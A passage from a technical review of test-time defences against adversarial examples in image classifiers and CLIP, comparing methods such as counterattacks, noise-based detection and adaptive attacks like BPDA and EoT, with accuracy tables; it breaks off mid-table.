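Alfarra and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with the layer attached. Accuracy rose by about 19 points on average, and on the best network from 60.53% to 79.21%. Worst-case accuracy cannot have risen, because, as they point out, a perturbation that fools the static model also fools the defended one. The static model's robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the defended model's worst-case accuracy, not a lower bound as they conclude. AutoAttack fools the best static model on 39.47% of the images, so the defended model's worst-case accuracy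 is at most 60.53%. AutoAttack measured 79.21% because it failed to find perturbations that exist.

Most defences in this field can easily withstand attacks transferred from the static model, but the anti-adversary layer struggles with them because it cannot correct the wrong predictions they cause.

### Making the model more certain instead of the input

Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, pursue a similar aim by changing the model. Their method, dent, lowers the entropy of the network's predictions, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, at inference time. Entropy is highest when all labels are equally likely and zero when one label has all the probability. Dent lowers it by adjusting the scale and shift values in the normalisation layers, which are a small share of the network's parameters. It also re-estimates the averages those layers use, and some versions blur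 the input by an amount the method determines.

Lowering entropy is equivalent to maximising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction and a uniform distribution. Hedge Defense maximises the same divergence with the two distributions swapped. Both methods, like the anti-adversary layer, therefore favour an uneven prediction without specifying which label should have the highest probability.

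Unlike the layer, dent corrects many wrong predictions. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, perturbations computed on the static model with a budget of 1.5/255 reduced accuracy to 11.6%. Dent raised this to 82.5%, but only to 21.2% when the attacker ran AutoAttack on the adapting model. Dent usually adapts to a batch of 128 images, which all share the new parameters. An update that makes predictions more certain over the batch as a whole can change the label of a single image, which may explain the corrections.

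Wang and colleagues raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.5% to 74.7% with 30 updates to shared parameters, and to 82.3% with six updates to separate parameters for each image. Ten updates require about 26 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction.

### Away from the predicted label

Morimoto and colleagues use the opposite sign, moving an input that a detector has flagged as attacked away from its predicted label until the label changes. In the simplest version, the defender computes the gradient once, keeps only its signs, and lengthens the step by 0.001 at a time, about a quarter of the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record. They motivate the method with the example of a self-driving car that encounters a tampered stop sign. Detecting the attack allows the car to ignore the image, but it still has to recognize the sign in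 order to stop.

The detector is essential because, on a clean input that the classifier labels correctly, the procedure stops only after it has changed the label to a wrong one. If a detector falsely flagged 5% of clean images, a classifier with 95% clean accuracy would lose nearly five percentage points of accuracy.

The method also relies on the attack stopping just past the boundary of the correct label's region, so that the shortest path out of the wrong region leads back to the correct one.

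For each combination of dataset and attack, Morimoto and colleagues took 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The table shows the percentage of these images for which the one-gradient version restored the correct label. JSMA changes the most influential pixels one after another. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted label and moves back toward the original image along the decision boundary. The last two columns are for attacks that targeted the label the network had ranked fifth.

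| Attack | CIFAR-10, untargeted | ImageNet, untargeted | CIFAR-10, fifth label | ImageNet, fifth label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.2 | 92.6 | 12.2 | 15.6 |
| BIM | 100 | 99.1 | 85.6 | 89.1 |
| DeepFool | 100 | 99.9 | – | – |
| CW | 100 | 99.4 | 87.7 | 83.3 |
| JSMA | 99.4 | 99.9 | 76.7 | 85.2 |
| LocalSearch | 91.1 | 98.1 | – | – |
| HopSkipJump | 100 | 99.7 | 86.3 | 51.7 |

The method corrects more than 90% of untargeted attacks of every kind. A competing method by Kao and colleagues, which alters the image regions that seem to have led to the prediction, corrected 58% to 94% on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack.

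The correction's success depends more on an adversarial image's distance from the decision boundary than on its distance from the original image. Untargeted HopSkipJump perturbations on ImageNet were about 20 times as long as FGSM's, yet the method corrected 99.7% of them because HopSkipJump finishes close to the boundary. LocalSearch has no mechanism for returning to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, it required a corrective step 4 to 13 times as long as the other attacks did, and it had the lowest correction rate of the seven. A longer step moves farther along a gradient computed at its starting point and has more chance of entering a third label's region.

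Targeted attacks cause problems even when they stop at a boundary, because the label on the other side may be another incorrect one. The problem is moderate for iterative attacks because their perturbations stay short. On CIFAR-10, the average length of a BIM perturbation rises only from 0.27 to 0.44 as the target moves from the second label to the fifth. FGSM moves in a straight line until it reaches the target, and the average length of its perturbations rises from 1.1 to 9.2. A length of 9.2 is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 42/255, more than five times the usual budget, so the 12.2% partly reflects changes that a person could probably see.

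None of these tests covers an attacker who uses a full budget of 8/255 to push the input as deep into the wrong region as possible. The BIM perturbations were about a quarter as long as the PGD perturbations that Liu and Wei measured at that budget. The closest evidence is Wu and colleagues' second check, in which they attacked the predicted label of a TRADES network after a successful first attack. This restored the correct label in 66% of cases, well below the table's rates for untargeted attacks.

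### Reversal without a label

A defender can also use the model's internal representation of the image instead of labels. In the reverse attack of Mao and colleagues, the defender makes several randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the input and compares their representations. A small added network is trained on clean images to give copies of the same picture similar representations and copies of different pictures dissimilar ones. The contrastive loss measures how badly the network fails at this.

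Attacks on the classifier also raise the contrastive loss, even though the attacker doesn't target it. The defender can compute this loss without a label, and takes 40 gradient steps to lower it, with a perturbation limit twice the attacker's.

On six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the reversal raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2.3 points under 50 steps of PGD and by 6.6 to 9.3 points under AutoAttack. On what appears to be the same TRADES network, the reversal gained 7.5 points under AutoAttack and Hedge Defense gained 8.2. The two methods have very different objectives but nearly the same gains, as do Hedge Defense and TETRA. The gain may depend less on the objective than on how easily a small, structured change undoes AutoAttack's perturbations on adversarially trained networks. The objective still has some effect, since random changes gave a worse balance of clean and robust accuracy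 than the reversal did.

On average, the reversal reduced the distance between an image's representation and that of its clean version by only about 10%.

### Away from the current representation

CLIP has no fixed list of labels, so the user supplies them as phrases such as "a photo of a frog". CLIP's image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and its text encoder turns each phrase into an embedding of the same kind. The predicted label is the one whose phrase embedding is most similar to the image embedding. A defence that does not depend on the phrases can protect every use of the image encoder.

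The test-time counterattack of Xing and colleagues looks for the change that moves the embedding as far as possible from where it is:

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 4/255} \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2$$

Here $f$ is CLIP's image encoder. The objective comes from an earlier method of attacking CLIP without labels. The defender starts from random noise, because at $\delta = 0$ the distance is at its minimum and the gradient gives no direction, and then takes two gradient steps. The final perturbation is a weighted average of the noise and the results of the two steps, with weights of about 2%, 12% and 87%. A preliminary check of how the embedding reacts to noise determines whether the defender takes the steps, which protects most clean images.

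It is not obvious why this should lead back to the correct label. If the encoder were linear, $\delta$ and $-\delta$ would move the embedding equally far, so the objective would have the same value for a step back as for a step further out. The method must therefore rely on curvature. A many-step attack may have already pushed the embedding about as far as it will easily go, so that a step back changes it more than a step onward. Xing and colleagues describe the attacked image as trapped in a "toxic surrounding" and the encoder as expressive enough to lead it away.

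The method was tested on 16 datasets against ten-step PGD, with an attacker who knew CLIP's weights but not the defence. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. "Flips and crops" means averaging the predictions for nine versions of the image.

| Defence | Clean | Attack budget 1/255 | Attack budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Random noise | 61.6 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Anti-adversary layer | 57.4 | 12.0 | 0.5 |
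| Hedge Defense | 56.6 | 13.8 | 1.2 |
| Flips and crops | 61.8 | 33.3 | 7.8 |
| Counterattack | 59.8 | 39.2 | 20.6 |

In the main test, the defender's budget was four times the attacker's. Against the stronger attack, the counterattack used five steps instead of two, and its average clean accuracy fell to 56.0%. Even with two steps, clean accuracy fell unevenly across datasets, dropping from 59.7% to 49.4% on ImageNet. At the smaller budget, simple flips and crops came within six points of the counterattack without using gradients, although their results varied much more from run to run.

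Xing and colleagues adapted the anti-adversary layer to raise the image's similarity to the closest phrase, without lowering its similarity to the others. Such a step can raise the correct label's similarity even more than the closest phrase's, which could explain how the layer reached 12.0% despite the argument that it cannot correct a wrong prediction. The step can also make correct predictions wrong, which would explain why clean accuracy fell by four points here but hardly at all in the original tests.

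Hedge Defense's small lead over the layer comes from one dataset, PCAM. Its tissue images have only two possible labels, and the attack made almost every prediction wrong, so almost any change of label counts as a correction. Hedge Defense scored 44.7% on PCAM and the layer scored 5.0%. Without PCAM, the averages are 11.7% for Hedge Defense and 12.5% for the layer. The counterattack's 52.9% on PCAM is also no better than guessing, but leaving PCAM out lowers the counterattack's average by less than a point.

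The other datasets provide better evidence that the counterattack moves images in a useful direction. If it sent them to arbitrary labels, it should do worst on the datasets with the most labels. But accuracy on attacked images with the counterattack is 64% of undefended CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, and only 34% on CIFAR-10, which has ten.

Adversarial training makes the counterattack less effective, the opposite of its effect on Hedge Defense. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of CLIP on attacked images, using other researchers' training objectives, and the counterattack added only 2.5 and 2.1 points to their accuracy. They found that such fine-tuning makes the encoder much less sensitive to changes in the pixels, so the defender's own changes have less effect. A third version, fine-tuned without labels, gained 13.9 points.

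### Giving the counterattack a destination

The right number of steps depends on the strength of the attack, which the defender does not know. Too few steps fail to move a strongly attacked image, while too many damage a weakly attacked one. *FPT-Noise* (2025) modifies the counterattack so that two steps are enough for attack budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, but this lowers clean accuracy by 1.12 points. Jiang and colleagues' more varied counterattacks raise CLIP's robust accuracy by more than 30 points across the same 16 datasets.

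Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, object to the objective itself. They argue that moving away from the current embedding without a benign guide distorts the picture's content. Their defence therefore also pulls the image toward the embedding of a blurred copy of itself:

$$\max_\delta \; \operatorname{sim}\!\left(f(x+\delta), f(x_{\text{low}})\right) - \lambda\, \operatorname{sim}\!\left(f(x+\delta), f(x)\right)$$

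Here sim is the cosine similarity, $x_{\text{low}}$ the blurred copy and $\lambda$ the weight of the push away. Blurring removes the fine detail that the attacks they studied mostly rely on. It also removes details needed to tell similar objects apart, so they use the blurred copy only as a guide instead of classifying it. Averaged over 16 datasets, the method beats the best earlier defence by 6.9 points against PGD and by 18.1 against APGD, a stronger variant of PGD that AutoAttack includes.

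Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, keep the original objective but apply it to two views of the image, the original and a slightly rotated, shifted or otherwise altered copy. Each view gets its own four-step counterattack with a budget of 8/255. The defence scales this perturbation by an estimate of how badly the view is corrupted, then averages the two views' similarities to each phrase. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on ten datasets under attacks computed on undefended CLIP. The R-TPT defence adjusts the wording of the phrases for each image.

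| Attack | Original counterattack | R-TPT | Two-view counterattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps, budget 4/255 | 6.8 | 37.5 | 45.2 |
| AutoAttack | 8.4 | 43.4 | 47.4 |
| CW | 42.3 | 41.4 | 47.5 |

The original method nearly fails against PGD and AutoAttack but remains effective against CW, whose perturbations were also the easiest to undo in Wu and colleagues' tests. The two-view method has a clean accuracy of 58.7%, compared with 58.9% for undefended CLIP, and takes 0.14 seconds per image, while R-TPT takes 6.7 seconds.

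Its lead over the original is smaller when the attack is shorter. On five other datasets, under ten steps of PGD with the same budget, it scored 36.8%, compared with 23.9% for the original. The anti-adversary layer and Hedge Defense each scored about 1%. Using more than one view accounts for little of the improvement, despite the paper's title. Kim and Um found that going from one view to several added nearly five points, whereas replacing their corruption estimate with the original noise check made robustness very low. Much of the original method's weakness therefore seems to come from how it decides which images to counterattack.

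*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest of these defences, which first edits the model to make attacked images easier to detect. The defender uses 1,000 ImageNet images and their attacked versions to compute how an attack typically shifts the activations in one layer. The defender then makes a small change to that layer's weights so that such a shift produces a strong signal in a chosen direction, such as that of the phrase "a white teapot". If an image produces a strong signal, the defender takes two steps away from its current embedding and a third toward activations typical of clean images.

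This raised average accuracy on 16 datasets from 1.0% to 52.3% under PGD with a budget of 1/255. The 52.3% is not directly comparable with the 39.2% above, because it comes from a different version of CLIP. The 1,000 attacked images came from the same attack as in the main test, ten-step PGD with a budget of 1/255, although the paper reports that the defence also works against other attacks.

### Where each rule expects the correct label

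The anti-adversary layer relies on the model's existing prediction being correct, so it suits clean images, which it keeps safe. Morimoto and colleagues' re-attack relies instead on the correct label lying across the nearest boundary, so it repairs an attacked image if the attack ended next to the correct label's region.

The original counterattack makes the weaker assumption that the correct label lies somewhere away from the current embedding. This allows for attacks that end deep inside a wrong region, but it does not indicate where the image should go once it has left. Its successors and the reverse attack add a reference that the attacker presumably did not control: a blurred copy, typical clean activations, or agreement among altered copies. Such a reference does not depend on which wrong label the attacker chose, but it must preserve what distinguishes the correct label from similar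 ones. A blurred photograph, for example, may no longer show which of two similar birds it depicts.

Any defence that moves an image away from its current prediction or embedding also needs a way to decide which images to leave unchanged. Morimoto and colleagues use a separate detector for this, while the CLIP defences include their own tests, which rely on different signs of an attack. Xing and colleagues counterattack an image if its embedding barely changes when they add noise, whereas Nie and colleagues do so if its embedding changes sharply when they blur it.

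## Are attacked inputs fragile or unusually stable?

Every defence that moves an image away from its current prediction assumes something about how far past the decision boundary the attack left it. Almost any small change can undo the attack if the image barely crossed the boundary, but an image deep inside the wrong region needs a large or well-aimed change. Published measurements seem to support both possibilities. Wu and colleagues, who designed Hedge Defense, found that random noise undoes many attacks. Xing and colleagues, who designed the CLIP counterattack, cite that result but report the opposite, that attacked images withstand small noise better than clean ones do.

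### Which attacks noise undoes

Wu and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 8/255 to CIFAR-10 images they had attacked in various ways. Some of these attacks stop early. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, as DeepFool does. Square and RayS, which query the network without using gradients, stop as soon as they succeed. PGD and its variant APGD keep raising the loss for a fixed number of steps and can use the whole perturbation budget.

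The table shows the share of each attack's damage that noise undid, which is the rise in accuracy after adding noise divided by the drop the attack caused. The last column covers a network Wu and colleagues trained themselves with the basic form of adversarial training.

| Attack | Ordinary network | TRADES network | Basic adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| RayS | 84% | 46% | 99% |
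| DeepFool | 78% | 27% | 4% |
| Square | 59% | 33% | −1% |
| CW | 17% | 14% | 1% |
| APGD | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| PGD | 0% | 1% | 0% |

On the ordinary network, FAB cut accuracy from 94.78% to 0.04%, and noise brought it back to 84.37%. PGD cut accuracy to zero, and noise restored none of it. The order of the attacks is similar on the TRADES network, though noise restores less of the lost accuracy.

Wu and colleagues attribute the fragility to when the attacks stop. Square and RayS need roughly 1,000 to 40,000 queries per image and take 20 to 30 hours to attack the CIFAR-10 test set, whereas PGD takes a few seconds. Square and RayS therefore stop at the first image that fools the network, one query after an image it still classified correctly. FAB stops at the boundary because it is designed to find the shortest way across. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker could let Square run longer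 or have FAB keep some distance from the boundary.

The last column only partly fits this explanation. FAB and Square had little effect on that network, lowering accuracy by 11 and 6 percentage points, while PGD lowered it by 36. Noise therefore had little lost accuracy to restore, but it is unclear why it restored almost none of it. Two of the four CIFAR-100 networks in the study show the same pattern, which the paper does not discuss.

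### Attacking the input a second time

Several detectors rely on attacked inputs lying close to a decision boundary. Morimoto and colleagues, who correct labels by attacking the input again, describe three. Attack as Defense runs an iterative attack on each incoming image and counts the steps until the label changes. It flags the image if the count is closer to those of known attacked images than to those of clean ones. AttackDist measures the length of the perturbation it adds instead of counting steps. A third detector repeats the CW attack, because an image that CW has already moved next to a boundary should need little further change to cross it.

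All three should work well against attacks that minimise the perturbation, such as FAB and the original form of CW. They have less evidence to use when the attacker uses the full perturbation budget to push the input further past the decision boundary. Morimoto and colleagues' correction method is also weak against such attacks.

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, start from a different view of clean images. In a space with so many dimensions, they argue, a clean image is itself close to a boundary with almost any other label. A gradient search finds that boundary within a few steps, but random noise almost never does, because very few directions lead there. Their detector therefore applies two kinds of test:

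1. It adds Gaussian noise and measures how much the predicted probabilities change. A large change counts against the image.
2. It runs PGD on the image and counts the steps needed to reach another label, once for a randomly chosen label and once for any label. A high count also counts against the image.

An image must pass both tests to be accepted. The second is the reverse of the one in Attack as Defense, which treats a low count as suspicious.

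Yu and colleagues followed 1,000 ImageNet images through up to 400 steps of a targeted attack on a normally trained network. When the attack ignored the detector, noise changed the predictions for attacked images far more than for clean ones, and further attack steps did not reduce the difference. These images also reached a random label in about as few steps as clean images did. When the attack was also optimised to survive noise, the images moved away from the decision boundary. After about 100 attack steps, they withstood noise as well as clean images did, but from then on they needed noticeably more steps than clean images to reach another label.

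The disagreement with Attack as Defense may come from what each detector counts. An image that has just crossed from "frog" to "ship" is a step or two from "frog", so a search for any other label ends quickly, but being close to "frog" doesn't shorten a search for "truck".

These results are harder to reconcile with the PGD images of Wu and colleagues, which stayed misclassified under noise even though PGD also did not account for any defence. The attacks had different goals. PGD raises the loss for the correct label without limit. Yu and colleagues aimed to reproduce the clean image's probabilities with two labels swapped, so if the clean image had 80% "frog", the attack aimed for 80% "ship" and no higher. They chose this goal because pushing the probability to an extreme makes it change more under noise. The two teams also measured different things, since probabilities can shift a great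 deal without changing the label.

### Comparing gradients before and after noise

An input can also be fragile in a way that doesn't show in its label. *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2021, a different team from the one behind Hedge Defense) examines how noise changes the gradient's effect. Its detector takes one very small FGSM step, about a third of the smallest difference an image file can record, and measures the direction in which the network's internal features move. It then alters at most three pixels at random, repeats the step and compares the two directions, which differ markedly for attacked images but stay similar for clean ones.

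The full detector does this for several of the most likely labels and adds a comparison with the nearest clean image of the predicted class. A small classifier then combines the similarities. Across five attacks, including PGD, the detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one an average of 97.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98.6% on ImageNet. These figures are for the full detector, so they do not measure how much the noise comparison contributes alone.

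When the detector used the predicted label, attacked images often resembled their clean neighbours from that class, which the team attributes to the attack overfitting to that label. The detector separated attacked from clean images better when it used the second most likely label or compared the images after the random change. An attacked image can therefore appear stable in its wrong class but be unstable in other respects.

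If altering three pixels changes what a gradient step does to the features, a single gradient at the attacked image is an unreliable guide to undoing the attack. It still carries some information, since Morimoto and colleagues found that their steps pointed against the attack much more than chance would predict, but averaging gradients over several noisy copies of the image might work better.

### Small noise and the ratio τ

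Xing and colleagues measure movement in CLIP's representation instead of changes of label. For an image $x$, random noise $n$ and image encoder $f$, they define

$$\tau = \frac{\|f(x+n) - f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

The ratio $\tau$ is the distance that noise moves an embedding, divided by the embedding's length. If an embedding has length 10 and the noise moves it by 1.5, then $\tau$ is 0.15. Xing and colleagues averaged $\tau$ over 100 images from each of 16 datasets, before and after a PGD attack with a budget of 1/255. Under noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255, the embeddings of attacked images moved less than those of clean images, which they call "false stability". Under much stronger noise, the movement of the attacked images' embeddings grew disproportionately.

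Their defence uses this to decide when to counterattack. It adds noise of up to 4/255 and computes $\tau$. If $\tau$ is below 0.2, it treats the image as falsely stable and counterattacks. Otherwise, it stops and lets CLIP classify the noisy image. The table gives accuracy in per cent for different thresholds, with two counterattack steps and an attack budget of 1/255. The averages cover all 16 datasets.

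| Threshold | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, attacked | Average, attacked | Average, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 61.6 |
| 0.10 | 2.2 | 19.0 | 18.1 | 61.5 |
| 0.15 | 7.6 | 33.1 | 31.8 | 61.0 |
| 0.20 | 28.8 | 38.4 | 39.2 | 59.8 |
| 0.30 | 50.1 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 54.2 |
| 0.40 | 52.4 | 40.9 | 44.5 | 47.8 |

A threshold of 0.2 is a sensible compromise on average, but it suits few individual datasets. On CIFAR-10, the counterattack could reach 52.4% accuracy, but this threshold gives up nearly half of the possible gain because many attacked images have a higher $\tau$. It hardly affects clean CIFAR-10 images, whose accuracy is 81.18% with either the full defence or noise alone. On ImageNet, it catches most of the attacked images that the counterattack can rescue, but also many clean ones, which accounts for the ten-point loss of clean accuracy.

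Xing and colleagues explain false stability with a linear approximation. Small noise $n$ moves the embedding by about $J(x)\,n$, where $J(x)$ is the matrix of slopes at $x$. PGD follows the directions in which the loss responds most strongly, and random noise has only a tiny component along those directions. From this, Xing and colleagues conclude that $\|J(x')\,n\|$ at the attacked image $x'$ is smaller than $\|J(x)\,n\|$ at the clean image $x$. But random noise also has only a tiny component along any particular direction at the clean image, so the conclusion requires the slopes themselves to be smaller at $x'$. That would be plausible if PGD increases the loss until it reaches a flat region, but the derivation does not establish it.

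Xing and colleagues contradict Wu and colleagues less than it seems. Xing and colleagues tested only iterative attacks that maximise the classification loss, and for PGD, Wu and colleagues also found that small noise changes almost nothing. The teams differ mainly in that Xing and colleagues generalise from PGD, while Wu and colleagues generalise from attacks that stop early.

### Strong noise

Whether attacked images seem fragile or unusually stable depends as much on how much noise the defender adds as on the attack. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) measured how far CLIP embeddings moved over a wide range of noise strengths, using 100-step PGD attacks with a budget of 4/255. Under weak noise, the embeddings of attacked images moved slightly less than those of clean images, but under stronger noise they moved much further. The same reversal appeared with Gaussian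 noise, with changes of colour and geometry, with attack budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and with attacks that ignore the labels and only distort the image's representation.

Accuracy showed the same pattern. Averaged over eight datasets, the CLIP model without a defence correctly classified 76.1% of clean images and 0.01% of attacked ones. Noise of up to 4/255, the same strength as the attack, gave no useful protection. Noise of up to 48/255 raised accuracy on attacked images to 60.5% but lowered accuracy on clean images by about ten points.

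Malik and colleagues picture attacked images as sitting in small, isolated pockets of the representation space. Weak noise leaves the image inside its pocket, and strong noise pushes it out. They also found that strongly noised attacked images end up in nearly the same region as strongly noised clean ones. This suggests that the crossing occurs because attacked images start much further from that region. Their large movement under strong noise would then mostly reflect how far the attack had displaced them.

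That account would also explain why adversarial training removes the effect. In two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, clean and attacked images moved by similar amounts at every noise strength, and added noise did not meaningfully improve accuracy on attacked images. Adversarial training limits how far an attack can move the representation, so there is little distance to recover. Xing and colleagues had a related problem when they fine-tuned CLIP on attacked images. The encoder became so insensitive to noise that they had to compute $\tau$ with the original encoder, even when defending a fine-tuned one.

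So almost any disturbance can undo attacks that stop at the boundary, while full-budget PGD attacks withstand small noise but, at least in CLIP, not strong noise. Strong noise seems unlikely to work as well on small CIFAR images, since noise alone did not generally restore the correct label in Roth and colleagues' tests.

### Why accuracy can rise with the number of attack steps

One of Zhang and Xu's stranger results is that their defence does better against longer attacks. The table gives percentage accuracy under untargeted PGD for their mixup models and, in the last two rows, for the CIFAR-10 model with interpolated adversarial training.

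| Dataset and defence | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 13.5 | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient steps | 26.5 | 27.2 | 31.7 |
| CIFAR-100, noise | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-100, gradient steps | 9.2 | 12.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10 adversarially trained, noise | 55.6 | 53.7 | 53.5 |
| CIFAR-10 adversarially trained, gradient steps | 60.1 | 60.8 | 60.9 |

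Zhang and Xu conclude that long attacks overfit to the input, so a small displacement undoes them. If that were the whole explanation, noise should also work better against longer attacks, because it displaces the image too, but it works less well. Measured by resistance to noise, the extra steps make the perturbation more robust.

Another explanation is that PGD raises the loss of the static model, while Zhang and Xu measure the accuracy of the defended one. PGD can reach the edge of its budget here in four steps. The remaining steps adjust the perturbation within the budget to raise the static model's loss further, but this may not make it more effective after the defender's step.

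Wu and colleagues' results contain a close parallel. APGD maximises the same loss as PGD but adapts its step size, so it optimises better. On the undefended TRADES network it is the stronger attack, leaving 55.08% accuracy against PGD's 55.83%. After random noise is added, the two attacks are about equally strong, leaving 56.06% and 56.03%. After Hedge Defense, which itself starts with noise, APGD is clearly weaker, leaving 62.24% accuracy against PGD's 58.99%.

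A mismatch of targets explains why accuracy need not fall with more attack steps, but it does not by itself explain a rise. Repeated steps may align the perturbation with the slopes around the point where the attack ends, and the defender's step follows those slopes in reverse. Overfitting to the static model, rather than to the input, would describe much the same effect. Such alignment would fit the cosines that Morimoto and colleagues measured. A single defensive step pointed much more directly against perturbations from BIM, which takes many steps, than against those from FGSM, which takes one. However, their BIM attacks stopped near the boundary, so the comparison is only suggestive.

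An attacker with 200 steps available can stop after ten, so the rise in accuracy, whatever its cause, is not a sign of robustness to strong attackers. On the CIFAR-10 mixup model, accuracy against the best of the three attack lengths is at most 26.5%. The 31.7% shows only that the longest attack was a poor choice against this defence. When an attack becomes less successful with more steps, the attacker has usually been solving a different problem from the one being scored.

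### Defending only suspicious inputs

A defence that damages clean images becomes more attractive if the defender can avoid applying it to most of them. To decide which images to defend, Malik and colleagues add strong noise, of up to 24/255, once and measure how far the embedding moves, without dividing by its length. If it moves by more than 0.85, they apply the defence. Otherwise, CLIP classifies the original image. Xing and colleagues instead defend images whose embeddings move little.

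The table compares the two rules for the same counterattack, with results again averaged over eight datasets. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, shows the share of incoming images that must be attacked for the defence to make fewer errors overall than no defence.

| When the counterattack runs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
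| On every image | 21.3% | 70.9% | 44% |
| Little movement under weak noise | 61.7% | 69.7% | 17% |
| Much movement under strong noise | 73.2% | 69.6% | 4% |

The strong-noise rule leaves about 90% of clean images untouched and loses almost no accuracy under attack. Malik and colleagues chose its settings on the same eight datasets, which may slightly inflate its results, but the same settings also raised the mean of clean and attacked accuracy from 56.1% to 66.2% on ImageNet and four variants of it. The break-even share of attacked images, 4%, is still high for a service that is rarely attacked. Such a service would benefit only if errors on attacked images were far more harmful than ordinary errors.

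The accuracies under attack may also depend heavily on the model. Kim and Um measured only 6.8% accuracy for the original counterattack on ten datasets, under PGD with the same budget and number of steps. That gap is probably too large to come from the choice of datasets alone.

A similar rule could help Zhang and Xu's method, whose main weakness is its clean accuracy of 61.2% on the CIFAR-10 mixup model. If a detector left 90% of clean images alone and accuracy on the rest fell by as much as it does now on average, clean accuracy would be about 91%. None of these papers tests that combination, and the strong-noise signal has been shown only for CLIP so far. The rule would help Hedge Defense less, because that method is used on adversarially trained networks, where the signal largely disappears, and it reduces clean accuracy only slightly.

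The two noise rules also differ in how they treat attacks that stop at the boundary. If such an image has a high $\tau$, the defence of Xing and colleagues classifies a noisy copy of it, and noise alone often undoes these attacks. The strong-noise rule passes an image to CLIP unchanged if its embedding moves too little under noise. An attack that barely crosses the boundary may displace the embedding so little that the image is passed on with its wrong label. Malik and colleagues tested PGD, two variants of it and a version of CW, all with a budget of 4/255, but no attack that searches for the smallest perturbation.

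## What is left when the attacker knows about the defence

Most of the robust accuracies so far come from attacks transferred from the static model. But a classifier with a defensive step in front of it is a new classifier. If $\eta(x)$ is the defensive perturbation for an input $x$, and $f$ is the static model, the deployed system computes

$$F(x) = f(x + \eta(x))$$

An attacker who knows about the defence looks for a change within the budget that makes $F$ give a wrong label, regardless of the label $f$ gives. A transferred attack tries only one point per image, chosen for a different function. Success shows that $F$ is vulnerable, but failure doesn't rule out a successful perturbation elsewhere within the budget.

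Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all thirteen published defences they studied without needing new techniques. The original designers had already tested almost all of these defences against some adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues also estimate that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, so such attacks can rarely disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%.

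### Gradients through a defensive step

To run PGD on the whole system, the attacker needs the input gradient of $F$. By the chain rule, this is

$$\nabla_x L(F(x), y) = \left(I + J_\eta(x)\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\tilde{x}} L(f(\tilde{x}), y), \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \eta(x)$$

where $J_\eta$ is the matrix of slopes that describes how the defensive perturbation changes with the input. If the defence itself consists of gradient steps, $J_\eta$ involves second derivatives, which are expensive to compute. Other defences have no useful slopes at all. Suppose a defence rounds every stored colour value to the nearest multiple of ten. Values of 103 and 104 both become 100, so the slope is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

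Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around this. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced it in the 2018 paper in which they also circumvented Guo and colleagues' cropping. The attacker runs the real defence on the image, but computes the gradient as if the defence were a simpler function. If the defence changes the image only a little, the attacker usually uses the identity, which amounts to setting $J_\eta$ to zero. In the rounding example, the attacker rounds the image, computes the gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the unrounded one.

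Hedge Defense and Zhang and Xu's method take signed gradient steps, which keep only the signs of the slopes. For a given random draw, the defensive perturbation therefore stays the same until one of those signs changes. Between such changes, $J_\eta$ is zero and BPDA's identity gives the exact gradient, apart from any clipping to the valid colour range. BPDA misses the sudden jump in the defensive perturbation when a sign changes.

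Random defences need a second technique, expectation over transformation (EoT). The attacker doesn't know which noise or which labels the defender will draw, and so looks for a perturbation that works on most draws. At each step, the attacker runs the defence $n$ times and averages the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\!\left[L(F_r(x), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(F_{r_i}(x), y)$$

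where $r$ stands for the random draw. Tramèr and colleagues' attack on ME-Net, a defence that deletes many of an image's pixels at random and then reconstructs the image, shows how much the averaging can add. With BPDA alone, PGD reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 35% for an ordinarily trained version and 50% for an adversarially trained one. When they averaged over 40 random deletions at each step, accuracy fell to 15% and 32%. The same kind of network reaches over 40% with adversarial training and no ME-Net, so the combination was worse than adversarial training alone.

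The averaging has to happen inside the attack. Pang and colleagues had tested mixup inference, which blends the input with clean images, against an adaptive attack of their own. Their paper describes that attack in two different ways. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, and an average of several failed attacks is unlikely to succeed. They instead ran 50 steps of PGD through the whole blending procedure, with newly drawn images at each step. The network here is the one with interpolated adversarial training:

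| Attack on mixup inference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Transferred from the static model | 63.4% |
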